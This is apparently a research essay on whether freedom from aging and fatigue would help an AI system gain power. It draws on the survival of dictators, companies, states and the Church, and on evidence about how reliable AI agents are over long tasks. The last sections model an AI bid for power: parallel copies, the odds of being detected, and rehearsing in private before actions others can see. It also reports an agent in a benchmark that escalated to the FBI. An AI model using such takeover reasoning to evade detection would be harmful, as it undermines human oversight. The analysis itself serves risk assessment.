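The 2% figure is invented, and there is only limited evidence that any such group exists. The risk of overthrow falls as a reign goes on, but this may be because rulers become safer as they eliminate rivals, or because weak rulers fall first and leave the strong ones behind. Neither explanation implies that the risk falls to almost nothing. A ruler's security also depends on neighbours, the economy and military technology, none of which he can expect to stay favourable for 700 years. Sandberg's result is good evidence that agelessness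 would not transform the typical dictatorship, but it does not rule out a rare one that lasts for centuries.

### What survives a dictator's death

A regime can outlast its ruler. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz define a regime as the group in power and the rules it governs by. By this definition, 87% of regimes were intact in the year after the dictator's natural death, and 76% were still in power after five years. After other kinds of exit, such as coups, revolts and term limits, the figures were 43% and 32%.

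Uzbekistan is a typical case. Islam Karimov ruled from independence in 1991 until he died in September 2016. The constitution required power to pass to the chairman of the Senate, but the country's elite gave it to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, without any visible struggle.

Only about 4% of the deaths, three in 79, led to democracy within a year. The regime fell after 13% of the deaths, and in those cases a new dictatorship replaced it 70% of the time and a democracy 30%. By the same calculation, about 26% of other exits led to democracy.

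The 2022 article also reports that democracy followed in 8% of cases when personalist rulers left office at 65 or older after at least twenty years in power. The other 92% is easy to confuse with the 87%, but it covers rulers who lost power in any way, including revolts, and it includes cases where a new dictatorship replaced the old one. The 87% is the share of natural deaths after which the regime survived.

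The gap between 87% and 43% does not measure how harmless a death is, because dictators who die in office are a selected group. Most had ruled for a long time, and the people around them had repeatedly chosen not to remove them. According to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a university press release on the research, these supporters have privileges to protect and a strong incentive to agree quickly on a successor. Weaker regimes tend to lose their rulers in other ways before those rulers die of old age. Part of the contrast is also true by definition. Coups took place in 6% of the years in which a dictator died and in 32% of the years in which one left by other means, but those other means include coups.

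A fairer test follows the same regimes over time. By the year after the ruler's death, 13% of them had fallen, and about 3% a year fell over the next four years. The period just after the death was therefore about four times as dangerous as a normal year. About ten of the 79 regimes fell in that period, and two or three of them would probably have fallen anyway at the later rate. That leaves seven or eight collapses in 67 years that might not have happened if the ruler had lived. This number is approximate, and the later years may look safe partly because the most fragile regimes had already fallen.

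The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided the selection problem by studying assassination attempts. Whether a bullet hits is largely luck, so autocrats who survived an attempt are a good comparison group for those who did not. NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008) reports that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year if an attempt on an autocrat succeeded than if it failed. Killing an elected leader had no comparable effect on institutions.

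This is the best evidence that an autocrat's death can itself change a country. The effect is one additional move towards democracy for about every eight autocrats killed. A natural death may well have a smaller effect. An assassination is sudden and often carried out by organised opponents ready to exploit it, whereas a long illness gives the elite time to prepare. Some of the difference between successful and failed attempts may also arise because leaders who survived cracked down.

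Caplan's examples are compatible with all this, because he was writing about how harshly a regime rules as well as how long it lasts. The Soviet regime outlived Stalin by 38 years, but his successors abandoned much of the terror. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tends to ease in the five years after a long-time dictator leaves, most of all when he was personalist. They caution that repression may just be returning to normal, since it usually rises towards the end of such reigns. Either way, a successor often keeps the regime but drops part of the old ruler's programme, which is a form of value drift. A human or AI ruler that never needed a successor might keep both the regime and the programme, and keeping the programme may be the more important advantage for the argument about AI.

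### How monarchies handled succession

In European monarchies, successions substantially raised the risk of civil war, but much less so under primogeniture, where the eldest son inherited automatically. Opalo (2020), in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, quotes this finding from research on 28 states over 800 years that used the natural deaths of monarchs to isolate the effect of a change of ruler.

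Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, explain why the rule helped. An autocrat without a clear heir has what they call a coordination problem. As he ages, his supporters realise that he will soon be unable to reward them, and they start preparing for the struggle after his death or even try to pre-empt it. Naming an heir solves this but creates the crown-prince problem, since the heir gains the means and a motive to take over early. The economist Gordon Tullock had suggested that primogeniture eases both problems, because everyone knows who comes next and the heir, a generation younger than the king, has time to wait.

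Other succession rules solved only one of the problems. When nobles elected the king, he had no crown prince to fear, but nobody could be sure who would follow him. When the throne passed to the king's brother, the heir was usually an experienced adult who could lead an army, but he was also nearly as old as the king and might not live to become king unless he seized the throne.

Kokkonen and Sundell tested the idea on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Rivals deposed fewer monarchs in states with primogeniture than in states with other rules. By 1801 every European monarchy had adopted primogeniture or, like Poland with its elected kings, had fallen to foreign enemies. States also became richer and better organised over these centuries, so primogeniture may not explain the whole difference. Kokkonen and Sundell cite a count by Manuel Eisner in which murders of monarchs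 fell from 1.1 per 100 years of rule in the eleventh century to 0.19 in the eighteenth. If murder had been the only risk, an ageless king would have had a half-life of about 63 years at the eleventh-century rate and about 365 years at the eighteenth-century rate.

An unaging ruler's supporters would have no succession to fear, which should make them more loyal, but even a young heir would no longer have a reason to wait. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. Sandberg's model leaves out both because it bases rivals' behaviour on a world in which every ruler eventually dies.

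Modern dictatorships seldom have a formal succession rule like primogeniture, but a strong party or army can help settle who takes over. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that 6% of regimes with such institutions collapsed when the leader died, against 22% of highly personalist ones. Even among the personalist regimes, almost four in five survived. The leader's mortality therefore seems to account for only a small part of the risk to his regime, but for about a quarter of the risk to an average dictator's own hold on power, and perhaps half for an old and entrenched one.

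## Companies and states, which outlive their members

A company, a church or a state can replace members who wear out or die, as Rome replaced the soldiers it lost in its war with Pyrrhus. Its members can also work in shifts, and it has no natural lifespan. If endurance were enough to win and hold power, some organisation should have taken over the world long ago, and none has.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, cites the track record of corporations as a reason to doubt the standard argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that states are the better comparison because the US and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company.

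### Companies that do not age

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, analysed 26,561 companies traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales and as dead when it stopped. A company's risk of disappearing stayed roughly constant as it aged, so one listed for thirty years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one listed for ten. This held across business sectors. The main exception was that companies were less likely to disappear in their first few years on the market, perhaps because they had just raised money.

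The researchers estimated the half-life in four ways, got results from 7.0 to 11.9 years, and considered about ten years typical. The lowest figure is too low because it leaves out companies that were still going when the study ended.

With a ten-year half-life, the number of surviving companies halves ten times in a century, so 1 in 1,024 would last that long and about one in a million would last two centuries. Small changes in the half-life greatly change the share that survives. About one company in 320 would reach 100 years with a half-life of twelve years, but only one in 20,000 with a half-life of seven. Daepp and colleagues' figure for a century, 4.5 in 100,000, is close to the seven-year result because they used a hazard rate of 10% a year, which implies a half-life of about seven years.

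Some companies have lasted far longer than these calculations allow. The Japanese builder Kongo Gumi was founded in AD 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. The 2022 paper *On the Mortality of Companies* extrapolates a maximum lifespan of 283 years for companies that never merge, and Kongo Gumi lasted five times as long. A few companies are evidently much safer than the average listed company, just as a few dictators may be. Daepp and colleagues also suspected that very old companies are more common than a constant hazard rate implies.

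Having no natural lifespan does little to protect the typical company, though. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to 1911 also ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. Listed companies disappear about as fast as those reigns ended, even though companies cannot die of old age.

Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of the companies' disappearances, bankruptcy for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. Most of the rest left the stock market or ended for reasons that the database does not specify. If bankruptcy and liquidation had been the only risks, the half-life would have been about 125 years. That figure overstates how long companies survive, since many struggling companies find a buyer before they go bankrupt.

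After a company is taken over, its staff, factories and patents may all remain, but the buyer decides how to use them. If the company was seeking power, it has lost, even if all its parts survive. An AI model's weights could also survive but come under a new owner's control.

### Do states age?

States last much longer than companies. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, examined 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600. Their lifespans averaged about 220 years and followed an exponential distribution, the pattern that a constant hazard rate produces. That average corresponds to a risk of collapse of about 0.45% a year and a half-life of about 150 years. At that rate, roughly one empire in a hundred would last a millennium.

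Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test on 168 empires and again found that a constant hazard rate fit well. The mean lifespan was 298 years and the median 210. These averages depend on what counts as one empire. His database treats Rome and Byzantium as a single empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* also finds a constant risk, and cites a 2023 study by Sandberg, who modelled the reigns of dictators, as evidence that civilisations do not age.

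Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, used larger datasets and reached a different conclusion. They found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. One dataset, MOROS, covered 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800. The other, from the Seshat databank of historical societies, covered 291.

*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) counts a state as ended when its whole society collapsed, but also when a coup brought in a new dynasty or, in Rome's case, when a republic became an empire. The data therefore measure how long a political order lasted, and the organisation beneath it may have lasted longer. In the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), Kemp wrote that dynasties tend to be shorter-lived than other states because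 they often fall apart over disputed successions or when the family loses power. The risk of ending still rose with age when he and his colleagues excluded dynasties, so disputed successions cannot fully explain the rise.

The rise may also be an illusion. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, pointed out that a state which collapsed after a few years may have left no trace, or historians may have classed it as an uprising. Seshat mostly takes samples once a century, so its compilers could easily miss a state that fell between two sampling dates. Wand assumed that every state faces the same constant risk λₛ, and that its chance of getting into the data grows with its lifespan t. The lifespans that researchers see would then follow

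f(t) ∝ (1 − exp(−λₚt)) × exp(−λₛt),

where λₚ sets how quickly the chance of being recorded grows. If λₚ were 1% a year, for example, a state that lasted ten years would have about a 10% chance of appearing in the data, and one that lasted 300 years would have a 95% chance. Young states would then look safer than they were.

Wand's model fitted the MOROS data almost exactly as well as the model of rising risk, and the Seshat data slightly less well. He did not claim to have refuted Scheffer and colleagues, who had acknowledged that their sample was biased against poorly documented states. Present evidence can't show whether young states really faced a lower risk of ending or only seem to have because many short-lived states are missing from the records.

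These researchers disagree about the first 200 years of a state's life, but they all agree that the risk of ending is roughly level for older states. In people, by contrast, the risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). The title of Resilience's blog post on the research, *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), is misleading, because a state's risk of ending is about the same at 400 years as at 200.

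If states do become more fragile in their first two centuries, their members' aging doesn't explain it, because new members keep replacing old ones. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. An organisation of ageless machines could decline for some of the same reasons. It could exhaust the resources it depends on, or add so many rules that it could no longer respond to a crisis.

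### Rivals, factions and outdated habits

An organisation that outlives its members has an advantage over an individual, but other organisations have the same advantage. English merchants founded the East India Company in 1600. By the early nineteenth century, having replaced its staff many times, it governed much of India with its own army. After the rebellion of 1857, the British government took over its territories, and Parliament later dissolved it. The British state was more powerful than the Company and also did not depend on any one person's life.

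In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a 2022 computer simulation of states in Europe, Asia and Africa, growing neighbours annexed about 70% of the simulated states, and the other 30% fell to internal crises. These crises began when population growth left too many people competing for elite positions. Large states had fewer rivals able to invade them, but every one of the largest empires eventually fell to an internal crisis. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they are weaker evidence than a historical count would be.

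The historical record suggests that size does little to help states last. *Cliopatria*, a database of political entities, includes nearly 700 large states that lasted at least 50 years. States became much bigger after 500 BC but did not last longer, and most, including the biggest, ended within a few centuries.

Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, offer one reason why strong states might fall suddenly. In their mathematical model, each faction chooses between accepting its position and bearing the losses of a rebellion. A little discontent is usually harmless, but once political inequality has built up, the same amount can bring down the state. The state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. Lawson and Oak lacked precise data to test this, so they checked how much the result depended on their assumptions. Ciliberti found that empires that lasted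 less than three centuries generally did not shrink before they collapsed, which is compatible with Lawson and Oak's result. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026), by contrast, fits a single curve of rise, peak and decline to empires of several kinds.

Daepp and colleagues describe two theories of why older firms might be more vulnerable. In the first, a firm accumulates rules and stale business relationships until change becomes too expensive. In the second, it adapts so closely to one market that it cannot cope when the market changes. Either process should raise a firm's risk of dying as it ages. Since that risk is nearly constant, these effects must be weak, or the benefits of experience must offset them.

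An organisation can also lose its purpose. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio, and turned to birth defects after vaccines had largely solved that problem. An organisation can survive by replacing its original aim only if it puts its survival ahead of that aim.

### What the Catholic Church kept and gave up

The Catholic Church is the usual example of a long-lasting organisation. It has had more than 260 popes in less than 2,000 years, so the average reign is seven or eight years. In recent times, most popes were old when they took office. Few organisations have lost their leader to death so often, and the Church survived because it had a way of choosing the next one. Cardinals have elected the pope since the eleventh century, and since 1179 the winner has needed a two-thirds majority. Clerical celibacy also made it harder for families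 to keep hold of church offices. Even so, the system broke down in 1378, and for almost forty years two and then three men claimed to be pope.

The Catholic Church kept the papacy, its hierarchy of bishops, its sacraments and a fourth-century creed. It lost most eastern Christians in the Middle Ages and much of northern Europe in the Reformation. It stopped claiming the right to depose kings, and in 1870 it lost the last of the Papal States, the territory in central Italy that popes had ruled for over a thousand years. In 1965 it accepted a right to religious freedom that nineteenth-century popes had condemned.

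Tim Lenton, one of Scheffer's co-authors, made a similar point about states in a University of Exeter press release, saying that some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process". The Church is a poor precedent for a bid for power because it gave up most of its political power. It is also an exceptional case that people cite because it lasted. An AI system that survived as long by making similar concessions would have done so without getting or keeping what it wanted, unless its designers had found a way to prevent value drift.

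### What copying would change

One reply is that organisations are poor stand-ins for AI because they are made of people. *What's the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?*, a forum discussion, includes an answer arguing that states and corporations need humans and are full of competing factions that often fail to coordinate. Other states and corporations can also hold them in check, whereas a superhuman AI might face no rival able to do so.

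The ability to copy workers strengthens the reply. A company cannot duplicate its best engineer, and when she leaves, its files contain only part of what she knew. An AI system could run many copies of a skilled worker and keep what each of them learned. This would remove some, but not all, causes of failure.

| Cause of failure | Effect of copying and retained knowledge |
|---|---|
| Too few skilled members | Mostly removed, within the limits of the hardware |
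| Knowledge lost when members leave | Mostly removed, if the copies include memory |
| Factions and disloyal members | Removed only if the copies keep the same aims |
| Rigid rules and outdated skills | Remains, and may get worse |
| Stronger rivals or a forced takeover | Remains, though greater productivity may help |
| Exhausted land, energy or money | Remains |

Factions matter most here. If copies with shared aims could prevent every internal crisis, the simulated states would last only about 1.4 times as long on average, by the same formula as for dictators, because neighbours would still annex most of them. The largest empires would gain much more, because internal crises ended all of them.

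Copies of an AI system might not stay united. They start out identical but then do different work and accumulate different memories. Even identical aims would cause conflict if each copy wanted to be in charge. Perfect memory also has a drawback. Staff turnover helps an organisation change, because new employees bring new habits and have no attachment to old decisions. A workforce of copies that forgot nothing might need some other way to discard what no longer worked.

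Whether endurance would give an AI system an advantage over its rivals depends on who else has the technology. A state or company that ran its own AI copies would gain the same skilled labour and memory, and neither side would have an advantage in endurance. An AI system might still defeat its rivals through greater intelligence or a head start, but neither of those advantages depends on freedom from fatigue, aging or death.

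Nobody yet knows what share of organisational failures comes from the human weaknesses that copying would remove. A company may go bankrupt because a key employee left or because a competitor was better, and company databases rarely record which. Kemp hopes to add the cause of each state's end to MOROS, which so far consists mainly of dates. Researchers can use dates to estimate how long states last, but without the causes they cannot estimate how much longer states would last if their members could be copied.

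## AI agents on long tasks: whether anything like fatigue appears

A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. A machine that never stopped would work about 4.4 times as many hours, less any time lost to breakdowns. Employers already cover those hours without AI by using shifts. Five people can keep one post on a hospital ward filled day and night, although some information is lost at each handover. For work that anyone with the right training can take over, never needing rest is therefore worth roughly the wages of three or four extra people.

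Shifts help less when the work depends on one person's judgement, as a military campaign or a coup often does. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) studied sleep loss in 48 healthy adults. They allowed groups four, six or eight hours in bed a night for two weeks, and kept another group awake for three days. Attention and working memory got steadily worse in the four-hour and six-hour groups, until the deficits were as large as those after up to two nights without sleep. The participants' own ratings of sleepiness rose at first and then hardly changed, so they were mostly unaware of how impaired they were. A leader who gets by on six hours a night through a long crisis may be making worse decisions without noticing.

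An AI agent would show something like fatigue if it did worse on later steps of a job than on equally difficult earlier ones, and if a fresh start restored its performance. Few experiments have tested for both. Most of the evidence is about how long a task an agent can complete. Task length isn't a measure of fatigue, but it does limit how much an agent would gain from not tiring.

### The 50% time horizon

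The standard measure comes from METR, a research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long experts take, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, a larger share of shorter tasks and a smaller share of longer ones.

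The time horizons of AI agents have grown very fast. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But the last estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks and few remained that could show its limit. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported having about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, Claude Mythos Preview later reached roughly 16 hours, a level at which METR considers its measurements noisy.

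METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), uses a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The best current figure is therefore a horizon of about 40 hours, but it is rough because the length of the new tasks is partly an estimate.

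In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) warned that the time horizon measures the amount of human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long the AI can work by itself. When an AI solves a task, it is usually much faster than a person. An agent might therefore do a week's worth of human work in an afternoon, which would not show whether it can keep working well for a month.

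### Why a tireless agent can still fail

An AI agent that can do a day's work may be unable to do two days' work by carrying on. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggests that this can happen even if the agent gets no worse over time, because the risk of a fatal mistake accumulates. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work without a fatal mistake, and the same chance on Tuesday, it has only a 25% chance of completing both days.

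This is the constant hazard rate of the first section, with time measured in hours of human work and METR's 50% time horizon, T, as the half-life. Putting h = 0.69/T into the earlier formula, exp(−ht), gives the chance of success on a task of length t:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

Under the model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The model also predicts that the task length for 80% success should be about a third of the length for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

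One reason to expect a constant risk of failure per hour is that a long task consists of many smaller ones, and the whole fails if any part does. Ord inferred that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. An agent with a constant risk would be tireless, since its tenth hour would be no riskier than its first, but it would complete a task ten times as long as its half-life only about once in a thousand attempts. A long project therefore also needs a very low risk of failure per hour or mistakes that can be repaired.

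Ord later changed his mind about the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

When k is 1, this is Ord's original formula. When k is above 1, the hazard rises as the work goes on, as it would in an aging machine or a tiring worker. When k is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour. At k = 0.7, the hazard ten hours into a task is about half what it was after one hour.

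Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, found this convincing and noted that most values were near 0.6. *The Half-Life Tax*, an online calculator built on their work, puts k at about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had longer half-lives but no better values of k.

The value of k makes little difference for tasks about as long as the half-life, but a large difference for much longer ones. The table gives the chance of success for half-lives of 12 hours, close to the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and 40 hours, close to the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A 120-hour task is three weeks of full-time work for one person, and a 2,000-hour task is a year.

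| Value of k | 120-hour task, 12-hour half-life | 120-hour task, 40-hour half-life | 2,000-hour task, 40-hour half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 0.1% | 12.5% | Practically zero |
| 0.7 (within the range for leading models) | 3% | 22% | 0.002% |
| 0.37 (as estimated for people) | 20% | 35% | 5% |

On these figures, an agent with a week-long horizon would finish a year's work (2,000 hours) about once in 45,000 attempts. But if horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the half-life would itself reach 2,000 hours in about 20 months. Nobody has tested the formula on tasks of that length, and both the formula and the doubling trend could stop holding before then.

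A low k makes short tasks riskier because more of the risk of failure comes at the start. With a 12-hour half-life, an agent could do tasks of about 10 minutes with 99% reliability if k were 1, but of less than 2 minutes if k were 0.7. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and predicts a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord concluded that nobody knows which is right. An AI system trying to gain power would benefit from high reliability at every step that could expose it, but the estimates are worst at high reliability.

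### What the curves can't show about stamina

No model in Hamilton's analysis had the rising hazard that fatigue would produce. This is some evidence against fatigue, but it is weaker than it looks because METR's data show only whether an agent completed tasks of different lengths. When in a run the agent went wrong has to be inferred.

Mixing easy and hard tasks can also make the hazard seem to fall. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate of 35% an hour on half of its tasks and 3.5% an hour on the other half. The average hazard starts at about 19% an hour but is close to 3.5% after 20 hours, because by then the agent has failed at nearly all the hard tasks. Ord raised this possibility in his first paper. Such a mixture could conceal a mild fatigue effect.

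The same problem affects the comparison with people. In METR's data, the human testers succeeded on about 50% of 90-minute tasks. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes. He added that the curve combines people of different ability, which would flatten it even if each person had a constant hazard.

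The 20% in the table is also for an imaginary worker with the human value of k and the half-life of Claude Opus 4.6. The testers' actual half-life was an hour and a half, and with that the human curve gives about 3% for a 120-hour task, the same as for the agent. Neither figure is a believable estimate of how often an employee fails to finish a three-week project. Employees know their organisation, can ask for help and will hear from their manager if the work is wrong, whereas the testers faced an unfamiliar problem alone.

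Even the human times are uncertain. METR based the length of each task on the times of people who succeeded at it, and used estimates where nobody had. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. If the testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts by as much as individuals commonly differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time barely changed in any version of the analysis, so the horizons' growth rate is better established than their length.

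Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI could replace much human work. He objects that METR drew a very small, biased sample of people from its own circles. He also points to differences between the tasks and real work that METR acknowledged: every task can be scored automatically, the agents do not have to deal with other agents, few tasks require them to economise on a scarce resource, and few punish mistakes. Witkin's conclusion is too strong, given how consistently models have improved on the benchmark. But a struggle for power has all the features that these tasks lack, including opponents who will exploit a mistake, so he is right that a long horizon in software is a poor guide to success there.

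METR's newer tests included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design evaluations of AI systems, and METR's employees found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are failures of skill, which more hours of the same work would not necessarily fix.

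### What goes wrong during a run

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) looked more directly at how agents fail as a job gets longer. It measured length in dependent steps, each of which relies on the ones before. The study analysed 10,664 runs from nine models, ranging from 1.2 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier and are well behind those with week-long horizons.

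In three of the four kinds of task, the model received a stream of instructions and had to track account balances, follow the changing value of a variable, or make a series of edits to a short text. In the fourth, the model acted as an agent and had to follow a hidden chain to a target. It could discover each link only by inspecting the one before, so it could not plan the route in advance. A program checked every answer against the correct one.

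If each step succeeds with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H. This is Ord's constant hazard, counted in steps instead of hours. The formula described the results better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. An agent's half-life is 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and about 14 steps at 95%.

The decline was steepest on the hidden chain. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two steps, but with 16 the best success rate was 33% and four models never succeeded. Qwen2.5-72B had a perfect score at four steps, so a test that stopped there would have missed its drop to 87% at eight steps and 13% at 16. The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each model made only about 15 attempts at each length, so small differences between models mean little.

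Mittal found that shortening a language model's record of the job so far made its performance decline faster as the number of steps grew. The model rereads this record each time it acts, and a longer record gives it more to overlook. If that caused the decline, shortening the record should help, much as sleep helps a tired person. But with the same number of steps and a shortened history, each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.50, compared with 0.64 with the full history. When a model received all the steps in a single message, the decline was about as steep as with the full history, though from a lower starting point. Mittal concluded that the number of dependent steps drives the decline, and that an agent loses something useful when its own earlier working disappears.

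One result does resemble fatigue. In long runs, the average accuracy of each step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Mittal took this as evidence that the risk of a new mistake rises during a run, which would contradict Hamilton's finding. But the first mistake typically came about a third of the way through, and the models rarely recovered from it. If one wrong balance makes every later balance wrong, accuracy will fall during a run even when the risk of a new mistake is constant, so the decline alone doesn't show whether that risk rose.

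The two studies also tested different kinds of work. An agent that writes software can run the program, see that it fails and go back, while a model doing Mittal's running calculations gets no sign that it has made a mistake. Her projections for longer jobs deserve little weight. She applied the formula to an average reliability of 61% per step and reported 42% success at eight steps, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%.

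Agents that run for much longer can fail in stranger ways. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave models $500 to run a simulated vending machine, which meant ordering stock, setting prices and paying a small daily fee. Each decision was easy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, against $844 for the one person who tried it, but its worst run ended with less money than it began with. Some runs collapsed after the model misread a delivery date or forgot an order. In one of them, Claude decided that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The collapses did not coincide with the model's memory filling up, so a full memory does not explain these failures either.

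Newer models may be less prone to collapses like these. A second version of the test runs for a simulated year, and Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000 in early 2026. The rules differ, so the two amounts are not comparable, but a model that regularly collapsed halfway through the year could hardly have made that much. However, a simulated year is much shorter than a real one and includes none of the changes in equipment, staff and software that a real year would bring.

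Some researchers expect a slower form of decline, in which an agent gradually departs from its instructions. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) describes a financial analysis agent whose reports shift from stressing risks to stressing opportunities, without any instruction to change. If an agent's goals shifted as well as its tone, that would be value drift. In Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, designed to imitate how agents behave, drift cut the success rate from 87.3% to 50.6%. These figures follow from assumptions about drift and are not measurements of it. Rath proposes several remedies, including clearing a drifting agent's memory and restarting it from its original instructions.

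A restart is the closest thing an agent has to rest. Mittal's results suggest that current agents lose useful knowledge when restarted, as a mind would if it were restored from Sotala's snapshot of its rested state. A new instance starts without the old one's confusion, but it needs an accurate account of the work so far, which a confused instance is unlikely to provide.

### Agents at work inside companies

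Evidence from real jobs avoids some of the problems with tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. In October they succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a constant hazard, doubling the length should have cut 46% to about 21%. The smaller decline fits a value of k well below 1, but it may also be because employees give agents only the long tasks that seem suitable.

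The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Tired people do badly at watching for rare problems, so a tireless agent could plausibly have an advantage there. However, OpenAI's figures do not compare agents with people on a night shift.

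*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data of this kind to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. After adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, it estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take company researchers about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from METR's benchmark were 33 to 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because company researchers already know their own systems and would do the tasks faster than METR's testers. Even so, agents that need help with a large share of half-day jobs cannot yet run a campaign for years, however little they tire.

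### A hundred copies, a hundred attempts

Copying changes the calculation, because an operator does not have to rely on one run. Take the 120-hour task with a 12-hour half-life and k = 0.7, where a single attempt has a 3.1% chance. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the chance for each. With a hundred attempts it is 96%. On average, the first success would come after 1/p attempts, or about 32. With a constant hazard, p would be only 0.1%, and a hundred attempts would give just a 9% chance.

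People can also make repeated attempts, but one expert cannot make a hundred at once. AI's ability to do this is probably a larger advantage than being able to work more hours a day, but it depends on three conditions.

The attempts have to be independent, but copies of one model share its weaknesses. A 3.1% average could mean that the model has a 31% chance on one such task in ten and no chance on the others. In that case, a hundred attempts at each task would produce at least one success on only 10% of the tasks, and a thousand attempts would do no better.

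If 99 copies produce plausible failures and one produces the right answer, the operator also has to identify the right one. A test can do this cheaply for a program that either works or does not, but the only real test of a political strategy may be to carry it out. *The Half-Life Tax* takes into account the human time spent checking each attempt, which may cost more than the agents when many attempts fail.

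Finally, failure must leave the next attempt possible. An agent that writes a faulty program can delete it, but one that tries to take control of a company or a government and is caught has alerted its opponents. They can change passwords, disconnect machines and look for other copies. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of exposing the whole effort and ending it. If the attempts otherwise continue until one succeeds, the chance of eventual success is

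p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With p at 3.1% and a 1% chance of exposure per failure, the chance of success is 76%. It falls to 24% when the chance of exposure is 10%, and to 6% when it is 50%. If every failure is detected and decisive, the hundred copies are no more likely to succeed than one. Running all the attempts at once does not avoid the problem, because a single discovery could lead defenders to the rest.

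Much of a bid for power might still consist of work that can fail safely. Copies of an AI system could write and test software in private, or rehearse a negotiation many times before the real one. But if they tried to bribe an official and failed, they could not undo the effect on him before trying again. Repetition therefore helps more with preparation than with actions other people can see.

### Eleven days on Bun

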